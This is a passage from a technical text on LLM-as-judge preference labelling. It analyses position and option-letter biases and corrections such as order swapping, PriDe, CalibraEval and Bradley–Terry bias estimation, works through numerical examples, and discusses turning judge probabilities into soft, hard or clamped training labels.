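If the judge always gives its most likely answer, a swap changes the verdict whenever D is smaller in size than k. Two lightly edited versions of a story have a small D, so a swap can change the verdict even when k is modest. The flip rate therefore depends as much on the pairs as on the judge, and it would rise for close pairs even if k stayed the same. It is harder to establish whether k itself changes.

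*Judging the Judges* reports that consistency rises with the quality gap between the two responses, and names this gap as a major influence on position bias. The evidence is partly circular, so some of this pattern would appear in any data. The researchers measured the gap by how far a model's win rate was from 50%, and counted each flipped pair as half a win. If every pair flips, the win rate is 50% and the measured gap is zero, however different the responses are. Conversely, a model with a 90% win rate must have a position consistency of at least 80%.

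In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) avoided this by controlling the difficulty themselves. They gave five models 7,609 Italian reading-comprehension questions, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one, first with the passage that contained the answer and then without it. They also used 14,346 pairs of human-rated long answers from the WebGPT dataset and 807 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where users try to change each other's minds. In each Reddit pair, one reply had persuaded the original poster and a similar one had not.

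The table shows Gemini 1.5's accuracy when the right or better answer came first and when it came second. The last column is a rough estimate of k, calculated as half the difference between the logits of the two accuracies.

| Task | Better answer first | Better answer second | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with the passage | 93.0% | 90.9% | +0.14 |
| Questions without the passage | 76.5% | 61.2% | +0.36 |
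| WebGPT answers | 79.1% | 49.0% | +0.69 |
| Reddit arguments | 32.1% | 80.8% | −1.09 |

Answer order hardly matters when the passage settles the question, but it moves accuracy by 30 points on the WebGPT pairs, which most resemble preference labelling. The implied k grows as well, so the shape of the logistic curve doesn't seem to fully explain the larger effect. However, the estimate pools thousands of questions, which makes k look smaller when their difficulty varies widely. Labruna and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, but a handful of datasets is too few to show that.

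On the Reddit data, all five models favoured the second reply, including those that had favoured the first WebGPT answer. Labruna and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the models may treat the second argument as a rebuttal of the first, since the stronger argument often comes later in online discussions. If they're right, the direction of the bias depends on what the judge takes the two texts to be, and a principle such as "choose the more persuasive response" could produce a different k from "choose the more accurate response" with the same judge.

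The effect of order may also depend on the overall quality of the pair. Yin and colleagues repeated their experiment with résumés for four professions and with two more models, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. In both domains, all three models favoured the first option when both options were good and the second when both were weak, though the switching point varied. Yin and colleagues think the models may compare each option with an expected standard and exaggerate the difference for the first one they read, which would help a good option and hurt a bad one. Labelling data contains pairs of both kinds, particularly when the assistant is still learning, and a single average k would describe neither kind.

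Answer order can override a judge's preference. To test the claim that order only breaks ties, Yin and colleagues asked about the same colour pairs many times at a temperature of 1 and counted the choices over both orders. In eight of the twelve combinations of model and tier, the judge chose one colour significantly more often than the other, although at temperature 0 it had chosen by position. In one résumé comparison, the judge was 1.5 times as likely to pick one résumé as the other.

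Length seems to matter much less. *Judging the Judges* found only a very weak relation between position bias and the length of the question, the responses or the whole prompt.

### Order swapping, worked through

How well order swapping works depends on how the program combines the two answers.

Suppose the better response has D = 0.5, so a judge without position bias would give it a label of 0.62. Now suppose the judge favours the first position, with k = 1.5. When the better response comes first, its logit is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 and its label is 0.88. When it comes second, the worse response has a logit of −0.5 + 1.5 = 1.0 and a label of 0.73, so the better response gets 0.27. There are three common ways to combine the two labels for the better response, 0.88 and 0.27.

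| Method | Calculation | Label for the better response |
|---|---|---|
| Average the logits | (2.0 − 1.0) / 2 = 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Average the probabilities | (0.88 + 0.27) / 2 | 0.575 |
| Compare hard labels | one win each | tie, or no label |

Averaging the logits from the two orders gives exactly the unbiased value, because the position bias k is added in one order and subtracted in the other. Zhang and colleagues proved more generally that two orders are enough to separate the judge's preference from its position bias. They also proved that one order is never enough, because adding any amount to the preference and subtracting the same amount from the bias leaves the verdict unchanged.

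Averaging the probabilities gets the direction right but makes the preference look weaker. A label of 0.575 has a logit of 0.30, so the preference model would learn a gap of 0.30 instead of 0.5. The shrinkage is also uneven. With k still at 1.5, a true gap of 2 becomes 1.37 and a true gap of 4 becomes 3.18. If response X beats Y by 2 points and Y beats Z by 2 points, X should beat Z by 4. But the averaged labels for the first two pairs imply gaps of about 1.37 each, or 2.73 in total, while the label for X against Z implies a gap of 3.18. No set of scores can match all three labels, even though the judge's underlying preferences are consistent. Cai and colleagues point out this problem in general terms.

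Lee and colleagues averaged probabilities, which is a reasonable choice. Logits become very large in magnitude near 0 and 1, so if logits are averaged, an overconfident judgment in one order can dominate the result. If one order gives 0.9999 and the other gives 0.20, the average logit corresponds to a label of 0.98, while the average probability is 0.60. The two orders disagree about the winner, so 0.60 seems the more sensible label. Averaging logits is better in theory, but it requires a judge whose probabilities are reasonably well calibrated.

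Hard labels lose the most information. With k = 1.5, the two verdicts agree only if the absolute value of D is above 1.5, which means an unbiased preference of at least 82% for one response. Pairs with a weaker preference are recorded as ties or dropped. If k is the same in both orders, a response that wins twice is always the one the judge prefers on the merits.

Many judges now write out their reasoning and return only a verdict, so the program has no useful probabilities to average. Yin and colleagues recommend sampling such a judge repeatedly at a higher temperature, in both orders, and using the win rate. This works, but it takes many queries for close pairs. In the example above, the win rate over both orders would be 57.5%, and it would take about 54 queries in each order to distinguish that from 50% by two standard errors.

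If the letter A always marks the first response, swapping cancels the label term t along with k, but not the preference for length.

### The price of swapping

Swapping doubles the number of queries. At Lambert's estimate of less than a cent per AI label, a second query for each of 100,000 pairs costs less than $1,000, which is small next to the cost of training a large model. The extra queries matter more when the judge writes long explanations, or when it runs during reinforcement learning and training has to wait for the reward.

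The alternative is to ask once per pair, in random order, and use the saved queries to label new pairs. The preference model then learns the average of the labels from the two orders, which is close to what it would have learned from averaged probabilities. This may well be a better use of money for a developer with plenty of unlabelled pairs. It doesn't work for filtering or checking individual labels. As Yin and colleagues put it, randomising the order only randomises which option gets the benefit, so a label of 0.88 could reflect a real preference or just a favourable position.

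Dropping the pairs that flip has a less visible drawback. It would remove 18% of GPT-4's pairs on MT-Bench. On the story benchmark, it would remove a median of 41% of pairs, and two thirds for GPT-5.4. The dropped pairs are the ones where D is small, so the remaining comparisons are easy, and a preference model trained on them learns little about the difference between a good response and a slightly better one. Late in training, when most of the assistant's responses are decent, those close comparisons are the ones that matter.

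Recording flipped pairs as ties keeps the data, but *Judging the Judges* describes this as a practical convenience that doesn't reduce position bias. If probabilities are available, averaging them is better than dropping the pair or recording it as a tie.

### When k is not constant

Swapping only requires k to be the same in both orders of a given pair, so the evidence that k varies with the task and the quality of the responses doesn't undermine the method. If k is +1.5 for two good responses and −1 for two bad ones, averaging the logits cancels it in both cases.

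Trouble starts when k depends on which of the two responses comes first. A confident but wrong answer might mislead the judge more if the judge reads it before the correct one, for instance. Write k₁ for the position term when the better response comes first and k₂ for the term when it comes second. The average logit is then

D + (k₁ − k₂) / 2

With D = 0.5, k₁ = 1.5 and k₂ = 0.5, the result is 1.0, twice the true preference. The error can't be detected from the two queries, because they give only two numbers and there are three unknowns (D, k₁ and k₂). This asymmetry could arise if, as Labruna suggests, a model reads the second argument as a reply to the first, since only some arguments work as replies. No one has measured how common the asymmetry is.

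Queries with more than two responses are harder to balance. *Judging the Judges* reports that when models were asked for the best of three answers, GPT-4o's consistency on MT-Bench fell from 0.76 to 0.68 and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 0.70 to 0.34. Some models also favour the middle position. Yin and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, at temperature 0, always chose the second of three colours in one of the weaker tiers. With three responses, three orders can put each response in each position once, but covering every arrangement takes six.

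### Estimating k and subtracting it

A developer who knows k doesn't have to ask about every pair twice. If k is 1.5 and a single query gives a label of 0.88, which is a logit of 2.0, subtracting k leaves a logit of 0.5, or a label of 0.62. The simplest way to estimate k is to ask about a random tenth of the pairs in both orders and take half the difference between a response's logit when it comes first and its logit when it comes second. This adds 10% to the number of queries instead of 100%.

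Cai and colleagues build the estimate into a Bradley–Terry model. Their equation for the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is

logit(p) = sᵢ − sⱼ ± b

where the s terms are the judge's scores for the two items and b is the judge's position effect, the same thing as k. The sign is plus if i comes first and minus if it comes second. The program fits all the scores and b together, and b can differ from judge to judge.

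We can estimate the order bias b even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose a judge compares three items, X, Y and Z. It sees X before Y and gives X a logit of 2.0, sees Y before Z and gives Y 1.8, and sees Z before X and gives Z 0.7. Each logit is the difference between the two items' scores plus b. The differences around the loop, (X − Y) + (Y − Z) + (Z − X), add up to zero, so the sum of the logits, 4.5, equals 3b, and b is 1.5.

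Cai and colleagues proved that the scores can be separated from the position effect b if the comparisons connect all the items and there is at least one loop of comparisons in which b does not cancel out. The shortest such loop compares the same two items in both orders. The second condition fails if several new models always come first and several old models always come second. Every loop then crosses from new to old as often as from old to new, so b cancels out, and the position effect can't be distinguished from an advantage of the new models, however much data is collected.

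Tests on three benchmarks with human verdicts used the five judges that flipped most often on chat answers and kept only 5% of the swapped copies. Methods that ignored the order became much worse at predicting the human verdicts, while DIAL's accuracy barely changed. Adding eight artificial judges that picked the first response 90% of the time, whatever it was, also made little difference to DIAL.

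This approach needs k to be constant, or nearly constant, across pairs. Cai and colleagues simulated judges whose position effect varied randomly from pair to pair. When the effect had a standard deviation of 1 on the logit scale, the rank correlation between DIAL's estimates and the true human scores fell from about 0.97 to 0.93, still higher than the 0.89 from using the available human labels alone. The simulation didn't test a position effect that changes with quality, which Yin and colleagues found. A Bradley–Terry model could attribute some of that effect to a difference in quality.

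Preference labelling also presents a practical obstacle, because a pipeline often has only two responses per prompt, so each response appears in just one pair and the comparisons form no loops. The benchmark tests had many loops because they compared whole models, each with one score for all its responses. Without several responses per prompt, the developer has to go back to swapping the answer order in a sample of pairs.

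### Removing the bias from the judge

Answer order affects the verdict partly because of how transformers, the networks behind current language models, process text. They usually process each token using the tokens before it but not those after it, so the judge can use the first response when processing the second, but not the reverse. The model also encodes the distance between tokens, and the first response is further from where the verdict goes.

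One method changes this without retraining. It lets each response draw on the other, then uses the model's attention values, instead of the order in the prompt, to set how near each response appears to the model. Swapping the responses then doesn't change the calculation, so the method removes the position term without a second query for each pair. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which rules it out for anyone who uses a commercial judge through an interface. It also makes the model process text in a way that didn't occur in training.

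A developer can instead train the judge to give the same verdict in both orders. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how Whitehouse and colleagues did this in 2025 for a judge called J1. Reinforcement learning rewarded J1 for correct verdicts and for verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped. Writing-Zero, a system for training models on writing tasks, also trains its judge for order consistency. Most of the extra queries then happen during the judge's training, and labelling can use one query per pair.

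Rewarding consistency alone would be risky, because a judge that always picks the longer response is perfectly consistent. The reward for correctness is meant to prevent this, but it depends on pairs with known answers, which tend to be clear-cut. On a close pair, a judge that has learned not to use position could choose by length or formatting instead, since neither changes when the responses are swapped. The flip rate would then fall while c, the credit for surface features, rose. A developer who trains a judge this way should measure both before and after training.

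## Option labels such as A and B

Most feedback queries call the first response A and the second B. If a judge answers "A" too often, the cause may be position bias or label-token bias, a tendency to produce the letter A more readily than B, whatever the letters stand for. The additive model represents these biases as k and t, respectively, and queries in this format measure only their sum.

A model can prefer one letter because it starts out assigning some tokens a higher probability than others. "A" is also an English word that opens many sentences, and the exam answers in a model's training text may contain some letters more often than others. But letter frequency can't be the whole explanation. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models and found no consistent pattern of preference among models of different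 sizes that shared the same training data. They suspect that training data, model size and training settings all contribute.

### Varying position and label separately

*PageRecall* (2026) reports that its question-answering system chose option D on 22 of 50 questions, about twice as often as expected. D was also always the last option, so either the label or the position could explain the result. To find out which mattered, a developer has to vary the two independently.

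Two responses can be laid out in four ways, because a response can come first or second and can carry either letter. Suppose the better response has D = 0.5, and the judge favours the first position with k = 0.9 and the letter A with t = 0.6. The table gives the logit of the better response in each layout.

| | Called A | Called B |
|---|---|---|
| Shown first | 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.0 | 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.8 |
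| Shown second | 0.5 − 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.5 − 0.9 − 0.6 = −1.0 |

Moving down a column changes only the position and lowers the logit by 1.8, which is twice k. Moving along a row changes only the letter and lowers the logit by 1.2, which is twice t. The average of all four cells is 0.5, the judge's preference on the merits. Three cells are enough to solve for the three unknowns, and the fourth makes it possible to check whether the effects add. If they do, the two diagonals have the same sum, which is 1.0 here.

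The table also shows that "swapping the order" can mean two things. If the letters stay with the positions, so that A always comes first, the better response gets logits of 2.0 and −1.0. Their mean is 0.5, and both biases cancel. If each response keeps its letter when it moves, the logits are 2.0 and 0.2. Their mean is 1.1 because the position bias cancels but the full effect of the option letter remains, so the preference label is 0.75 instead of 0.62. If the better response had been called B, the mean would have been −0.1, and the worse response would have won.

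A developer could make this mistake by naming the new model's answers "Assistant A" and the old model's "Assistant B", then shuffling the order of the answers. Every label would then include an extra 0.6 in the new model's favor, and the preference model could learn to associate that advantage with the new model's style.

Two opposite biases can also cancel out. A judge with k = 0.9 and t = −0.9 looks balanced as long as A comes first. This does no harm until someone changes the option names, which exposes a position bias of 0.9 that earlier tests missed.

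Half of the layouts in the two-by-two test show B before A, which is unusual and may confuse the judge. When Zheng, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the letters on exam questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 63.9%.

### Where the distinction comes from

That experiment comes from the first study to separate the two biases systematically. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues used multiple-choice exams, mostly with four options. Moving every correct answer to A raised the accuracy of Llama-30B, an early open model, from 53.1% to 68.2% on MMLU, a set of questions in 57 subjects. Moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

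The researchers then measured how often a model chose the correct answer when that answer was option A, when it was option B, and so on, and took the standard deviation of those rates. The standard deviation is near zero for a model that treats all letters alike. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo on MMLU and on ARC, a set of science questions.

| Option names | Spread on MMLU | Spread on ARC | Accuracy on MMLU |
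|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 | 3.3 | 67.2% |
| The same letters, shuffled | 5.1 | 3.7 | 63.9% |
| No names | 1.0 | 0.6 | 66.7% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 65.8% |
| (A), (B), (C), (D) | 8.1 | 4.0 | 66.5% |

Shuffling the letters, which breaks the link between letter and position, hardly changes the spread. The spread almost disappears when the letters are removed and only position remains. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues concluded that label-token bias was the main cause, and that position bias was weaker and varied irregularly between models and tasks. For most models, the same held with only two options, the case that matters for preference labels.

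The conclusion is less secure than it looks from the table. Without letters, the open models couldn't name an option, so the researchers compared the probability of each option's full text. This changed the task as well as the labels and lowered average accuracy by 2 to 7 points. For two Llama 2 models, the spread on MMLU rose when the letters were removed, perhaps because the two biases had been cancelling each other out.

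### PriDe

Removing the names costs accuracy, so Zheng, Zhou and colleagues proposed a correction that keeps them. PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation) assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's prior for that letter, multiplied by its belief in the content. For response pairs it works like this:

1. Take a small random sample of the pairs, perhaps 5%.
2. Ask about each sampled pair twice, exchanging the responses but leaving A first.
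3. For each letter, average its log probability over the two queries. Both responses have now appeared under both letters, so their merits cancel, and a softmax over the two averages gives the prior.
4. Average the priors from all the sampled pairs.
5. Ask about each remaining pair once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

In the worked example, "A" has a logit of 2.0 when it names the better response and 1.0 when it names the worse one. The average, 1.5, gives a prior of 0.82 for A and 0.18 for B. If a query gives A a probability of 0.88 and B 0.12, dividing each by its prior (0.88/0.82 and 0.12/0.18) and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives A 0.62, which is the right answer. With two options, this is the same as estimating the position effect from a sample and subtracting it. The 1.5 is k + t, so PriDe removes both biases without measuring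 them separately, as its inventors acknowledge.

PriDe saves more queries when there are four options. Averaged over the 20 models on ARC, PriDe with a 5% sample needed 1.15 times the usual number of queries, reduced the spread by 5.6 points and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Asking every question in four arrangements needed four times as many queries as usual, reduced the spread by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7 points. The estimated priors hardly changed when the sample grew from 2% to 20%. They also transferred reasonably well between subjects, although Zheng, Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating them again when the material changes.

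### CalibraEval

PriDe multiplies every pair's odds by the same factor. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CalibraEval*, argued that the interaction between bias and judgment may be more complicated, and replaced the factor with a curve. The curve, g, turns the judge's probability for "A" into a corrected one. It needs no human labels, only a sample of pairs with three readings of that probability for each:

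- s₀, when A names response X and comes first
- s₁, when A still names X but comes second
- s₂, when A comes first but names the other response, Y

An unbiased judge would give the same probability for s₀ and s₁, and s₀ and s₂ would add up to 1. In the worked example the readings are 0.88, 0.55 and 0.73, so the judge fails both conditions. The method chooses g to make the following as small as possible, summed over the sample:

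[g(s₀) + g(s₂) − 1]² + [g(s₀) − g(s₁)]² − λ[g(s₀) − g(s₂)]²

The squared terms with a plus sign penalise the two kinds of inconsistency. A curve that returned 0.5 for everything would satisfy both conditions but be useless, so the remaining term rewards separating X and Y. Li and colleagues set its weight, λ, to 0.5.

They also require g never to fall as the judge's probability rises. The algorithm sorts the judge's probabilities from lowest to highest, adds 0 and 1 at the ends, and gives each point a step of positive height. The value of g at any point is the sum of the step heights up to that point, divided by the sum of all the step heights. Gradient descent adjusts the heights until they converge. A non-decreasing line through the results gives the values of g between the points.

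For hard labels, a rising curve only moves the cut-off that A's probability must exceed for A to be picked. In PriDe the cut-off is the prior, 0.82 in the example, and in CalibraEval it is the point where g crosses 0.5. The rest of the curve's shape matters only for soft labels.

In the additive model, the two conditions can also conflict, which forces the method to compromise between them. The correct values in the example are 0.62 for X and 0.38 for Y. This means g(0.55) and g(0.88) should both be 0.62 and g(0.73) should be 0.38, but no rising curve can pass through all three points. The conflict arises whenever the position effect is larger than the judge's preference between the responses, because g depends only on the probability of "A", not on A's position.

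Even so, both conditions helped in Li's tests, which measured how well a judge's verdicts agreed across the layouts on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect agreement). On the RewardBench dataset, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-Turbo) scored 20.1 without correction, about 27 with either condition alone, and 32.0 with both. The next table gives averages over three datasets of response pairs.

| Judge | Agreement, uncorrected | PriDe | CalibraEval | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, CalibraEval |
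|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31.1 | 37.4 | 39.2 | 72.1% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.6 | 23.7 | 27.6 | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Qwen-14B | 28.7 | 30.2 | 35.7 | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Qwen-72B | 77.5 | 77.9 | 80.0 | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| ChatGPT | 40.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 74.7% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 77.5 | 78.5 | 87.4% | 87.4% |

CalibraEval has the best result in every row, but the gains are modest. The weak judges remain far less consistent than the uncorrected strong ones, and GPT-4o's results barely change. Li and colleagues fitted the curve on the whole test set, but with ChatGPT, fitting it on a tenth of the data gave more than 85% of the improvement.

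An outside comparison by Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, was less favourable. It tested both corrections on three open judges and four datasets of response pairs. PriDe gave the more consistent verdicts in 9 of the 12 combinations. With Llama-3.1-8B on JudgeBench, a dataset of difficult pairs, both corrections lowered the share of pairs with the same winner in both orders from 34.8% to about 16%. The corrections were baselines for a competing method, so their settings may not have been optimal. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume without checking that either kind of correction will help a new judge.

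### Is it still the letter in newer models?

The competing method, like J1's training, rewards the judge for verdicts that are correct and stay the same after a swap. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues then changed the letters and the order separately, which is effectively the two-by-two test. The table gives the share of pairs on which the trained Llama-3.1-8B kept its verdict.

| Dataset | Only letters change | Only order changes | Responses swap, A stays first |
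|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 92.2% | 85.1% | 88.0% |
| JudgeBench | 79.0% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 82.0% | 82.7% |
| PreferenceBench | 62.8% | 66.9% | 87.2% |

On three of the datasets, order affected this judge more than letters did, the reverse of the 2023 finding. On PreferenceBench, by contrast, its verdicts were stable under the ordinary swap, which it had been trained on, but changed on more than a third of pairs when only the letters changed. It had apparently learned to be consistent only in the layout it was trained on.

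Evidence from larger 2026 models also points to position, though it comes from exam questions. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, showed models the four options of Ukrainian judicial exam questions without the questions themselves, and varied the option labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. How often it picked the last option depended more on the labels: 41.5% with Latin letters, 47.7% with Cyrillic letters and 31.0% with digits. GPT-5.6 picked all four positions about equally often. Ovcharov concludes that the bias on these questions depends primarily on position and secondarily on the label tokens.

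That is probably right for Sonnet 4.6, but the test listed every set of labels in its usual order, so a model that avoids whatever label starts a sequence would behave the same way. Only putting D or 4 at the top of the list could rule that out. In a review of the dispute, *GYROval* (2026) cites a result in which 43 models favoured "A" even with the options in random order. If A was still first in the list, that result also fits either explanation.

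The combined effect persists. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2's accuracy on English MMLU questions varied by an average of 4.4 points depending on the correct answer's label, and by 20.8 points in one of the multilingual tests. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt greatly reduced the variation for almost all models. The same kind of request had helped GPT-3.5-Turbo only slightly in 2023.

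### Choosing the names

In 2025, James Padolsey, an engineer at the Collective Intelligence Project, tested whether replacing letters with names that have no natural order would reduce bias. His *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports that eight models together chose "Response B" about 61% of the time in a suite of paired comparisons. Using names such as "ID_123" or a decorative symbol reduced the tilt by 4 to 7 percentage points, but a noticeable preference often remained.

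Subtracting that reduction from the 61% leaves 54% to 57%, so the names would account for between a third and two thirds of the tilt, and position for most of the rest. This division is rough because the figures pool eight models and a new name can introduce its own bias. Small wording changes, such as "(A)" in place of "Response A", moved the preference by 5 to 10 points or more.

Telling the judge to be fair does not reliably reduce position bias. In Padolsey's tests with options labeled "(A)" and "(B)", an instruction to avoid position bias increased the preference for the second option by more than 5 points. Li and colleagues tried a similar instruction, and agreement across layouts fell for five of their six judges.

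No set of option names seems to be best. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, compared letters with numbers and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better with letters, Llama 3.3 slightly worse, and GPT-4o about the same. Names that carry no meaning are safer. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) tested Laya, a model built to choose from named options that each come with a definition. When the researchers moved each name to its neighbour's definition, 79.7% of the decisions changed and accuracy fell from 56.4% to 15.5%, because Laya mostly followed the name. Laya is not a general-purpose judge, but names such as "baseline" and "improved" would risk the same error in a feedback query.

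### Reading the right token

A program that uses the judge's probabilities has to look up the correct token for each label. Most language models use different tokens for "A" and " A" with a leading space. If the query ends with "Answer:", the natural next token is the letter with its leading space. If it ends with "Answer: ", the space is already there, so the letter has to follow without one, which is a less usual way to split the text.

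*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 open models. Reading the letter together with its space raised every model's accuracy on MMLU, usually by less than 3 points. On another benchmark, it raised Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy by over 11 points. The choice of convention also changed which model ranked first. For Llama 3.1 8B, reading the letter and space together cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.6 points to 0.5. With digits as labels, the convention made no difference because Llama's tokeniser splits the space from the digit anyway.

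The safest course is to add the probabilities of each letter's two spellings, with and without a leading space, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) does. In a hypothetical case, " A" has a probability of 0.50, " B" 0.10, "A" 0.02 and "B" 0.08. The spaced letters alone give response A a label of 0.83, the bare letters alone give 0.20, and the sums give 0.74.

Brackets cause a similar problem. If the options are "(A)" and "(B)", the judge may produce an opening bracket before the letter when it completes "The answer is:". The probability of "A" as the next token is then almost meaningless. A program that extracts the label should either score the whole string "(A)", by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens in turn, or read the letter's probability after the bracket.

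Sometimes the judge is unlikely to name any option. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports one measurement in which the total probability on the four answer letters fell from 0.599 to 0.135 in one small model and from 0.857 to 0.123 in another, while the openings of ordinary sentences became the most likely continuations. Dividing each option's probability by the total hides this, because probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02 give the same label, 0.83, as 0.75 and 0.15. A program should therefore store the total along with the label and set aside pairs where the total is low.

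Chat-trained models are particularly prone to this. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) told four of them to reply with a single letter, then checked whether the letter with the highest first-token probability matched the answer the model wrote. The two differed on 10% of questions for Mistral 7B and 57% for Gemma 7B. Gemma usually began with the word "Answer:", and Llama 2 always began with a space. Reading a later token instead helped only a little. For the two models with mismatches above 50%, the written answers were less biased than first-token probabilities corrected with PriDe. The models are old, but a judge can be checked for the same mismatch with little compute by having it write its answers on a sample of pairs and comparing them with the probabilities.

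Many commercial judges don't provide token probabilities. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues estimated them for GPT-3.5-Turbo by sampling 100 answers per question and using each option's share of the answers. This is expensive, and if all 100 answers are "A", the share for B is zero, which has no logarithm, so PriDe needs a small adjustment such as adding half a count to each option.

A developer can run the two-by-two test without probabilities by showing 200 pairs in all four layouts and counting the verdicts. Each response appears equally often in each position and under each letter, so if the response shown first wins more or less than 50% of the time, that suggests position bias. The same result for the response labeled "A" suggests label-token bias. With 800 verdicts, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points.

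## Turning the judge's probabilities into training targets

Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.9 that response A is the less harmful of two responses. The program can store 0.9 as a soft label, round it to a hard label of 1, or shrink it towards 0.5. The best choice depends largely on how often the judge's 90% verdicts are right. If about nine in ten are right, the judge is well calibrated, and 0.9 is the natural label.

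### Calibrated to what?

A judge's label can be "right" in at least three senses. If the judge is asked which of two proofs is valid, there is a correct answer. If the question is which of two jokes is funnier, the usual standard is what people prefer, and a label of 0.7 should mean that 70% of them would pick joke A. If the judge is given a written principle, the standard is what a careful reader applying that principle would choose, regardless of what most people prefer.

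These standards can conflict. If response A is correct but only 60% of people prefer it, a label near 1 is calibrated to the correct answer and a label of 0.6 to opinion. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) similarly says that low confidence should flag likely errors when there is a correct answer, but should preserve real disagreement when the question is about preference.

People also differ among themselves. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on rating the relevance of summaries. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with those of experts and 0.06 with those of crowd workers, so a developer's opinion of Jev would depend heavily on which group they compared it with.

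Trusted labels for a principle take a lot of work to produce, because someone has to apply the principle to every pair by hand. Most of the figures below therefore use correct answers or human preferences instead.

### Measuring calibration

The Brier score is the average of (1 − p)², where p is the probability the judge gave to the better response. Lower is better, and a judge that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated by grouping verdicts by confidence, then averaging the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct verdicts, weighted by the number of verdicts in the group.

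Say a judge labels ten pairs, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.3 | 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.20 |

The ECE is 0.15. The Brier score is 2.85 / 10 = 0.285, which is worse than always answering 0.5. The two wrong verdicts at 90% account for more than half of the score.

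A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful labels. A judge that gives every verdict 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish easy pairs from hard ones. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) criticises ECE for this reason and reports other measures beside it. The judge in this example has a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by giving every verdict 50% confidence.

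### What each label asks of the preference model

Training pushes the gap between the two scores towards the logit of the label, so a small change in a label near 1 greatly changes the target gap.

| Label | Score gap |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 1 | no upper limit |

If a judge gives 0.99 where 0.8 would be right, the preference model learns a gap more than three times too large, and so does the assistant that trains on its scores.

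Hard labels don't always have this problem. If the right label for each of 100 similar pairs is 0.8 and the program samples the judge's verdicts, about 80 will favour the better response and 20 the worse one. A preference model that can't tell the pairs apart will then learn to predict 0.8. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used the same idea to train a model to predict whether it could answer a question. If 20 of its 30 sampled answers were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know".

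Always recording the likelier verdict causes the damage. All 100 labels are then 1, and a pair at 0.51 gets the same label as a pair at 0.99.

### Soft, hard and clamped labels at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues found that soft labels led to much better results than hard ones when the judge answered without written reasoning. They suspected this was because the soft labels were fairly well calibrated. The judge's probabilities were indeed reasonably close to its accuracy on comparisons Anthropic had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

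Written reasoning changed this. The explanation usually named the better response, so the judge only had to repeat that choice when the program read the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)", which were then nearly 0 or 1. These probabilities reflected how strongly the judge was committed to its stated choice, which is a poor guide to whether the choice was right.

Bai and colleagues responded by clamping the labels, replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. A range of 20–80% improved the results slightly and 40–60% improved them further, so they used that range for their main results. Without clamping, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

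The evidence for these choices is largely qualitative. The paper lists them among strategies that seemed to produce better and more varied responses, but gives no scores comparing soft labels with hard ones, or one range with the other.

Clamping also discards information. With a 40–60% range, labels of 0.61 and 0.9999 both become 0.60, and since reasoning pushes most labels to the extremes, nearly every pair ends up at 0.40 or 0.60. The clamped labels can't be consistent with each other either. If X beats Y and Y beats Z with labels of 0.60, the log-odds add up to 0.81, so X should beat Z with a label of 0.69, but the clamp caps it at 0.60.

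Such a narrow range may have worked because the judge was less accurate on the training pairs than earlier results suggest. If every label is either 0.4 or 0.6, the labels are calibrated only if the judge is right 60% of the time. Large models had scored well over 90% on an earlier, easier set of Anthropic's comparisons, but the training pairs were probably harder, since the same model wrote both responses. 60% also isn't unreasonable as a prediction of what people would choose, given how often Anthropic's own researchers had disagreed with crowdworkers.

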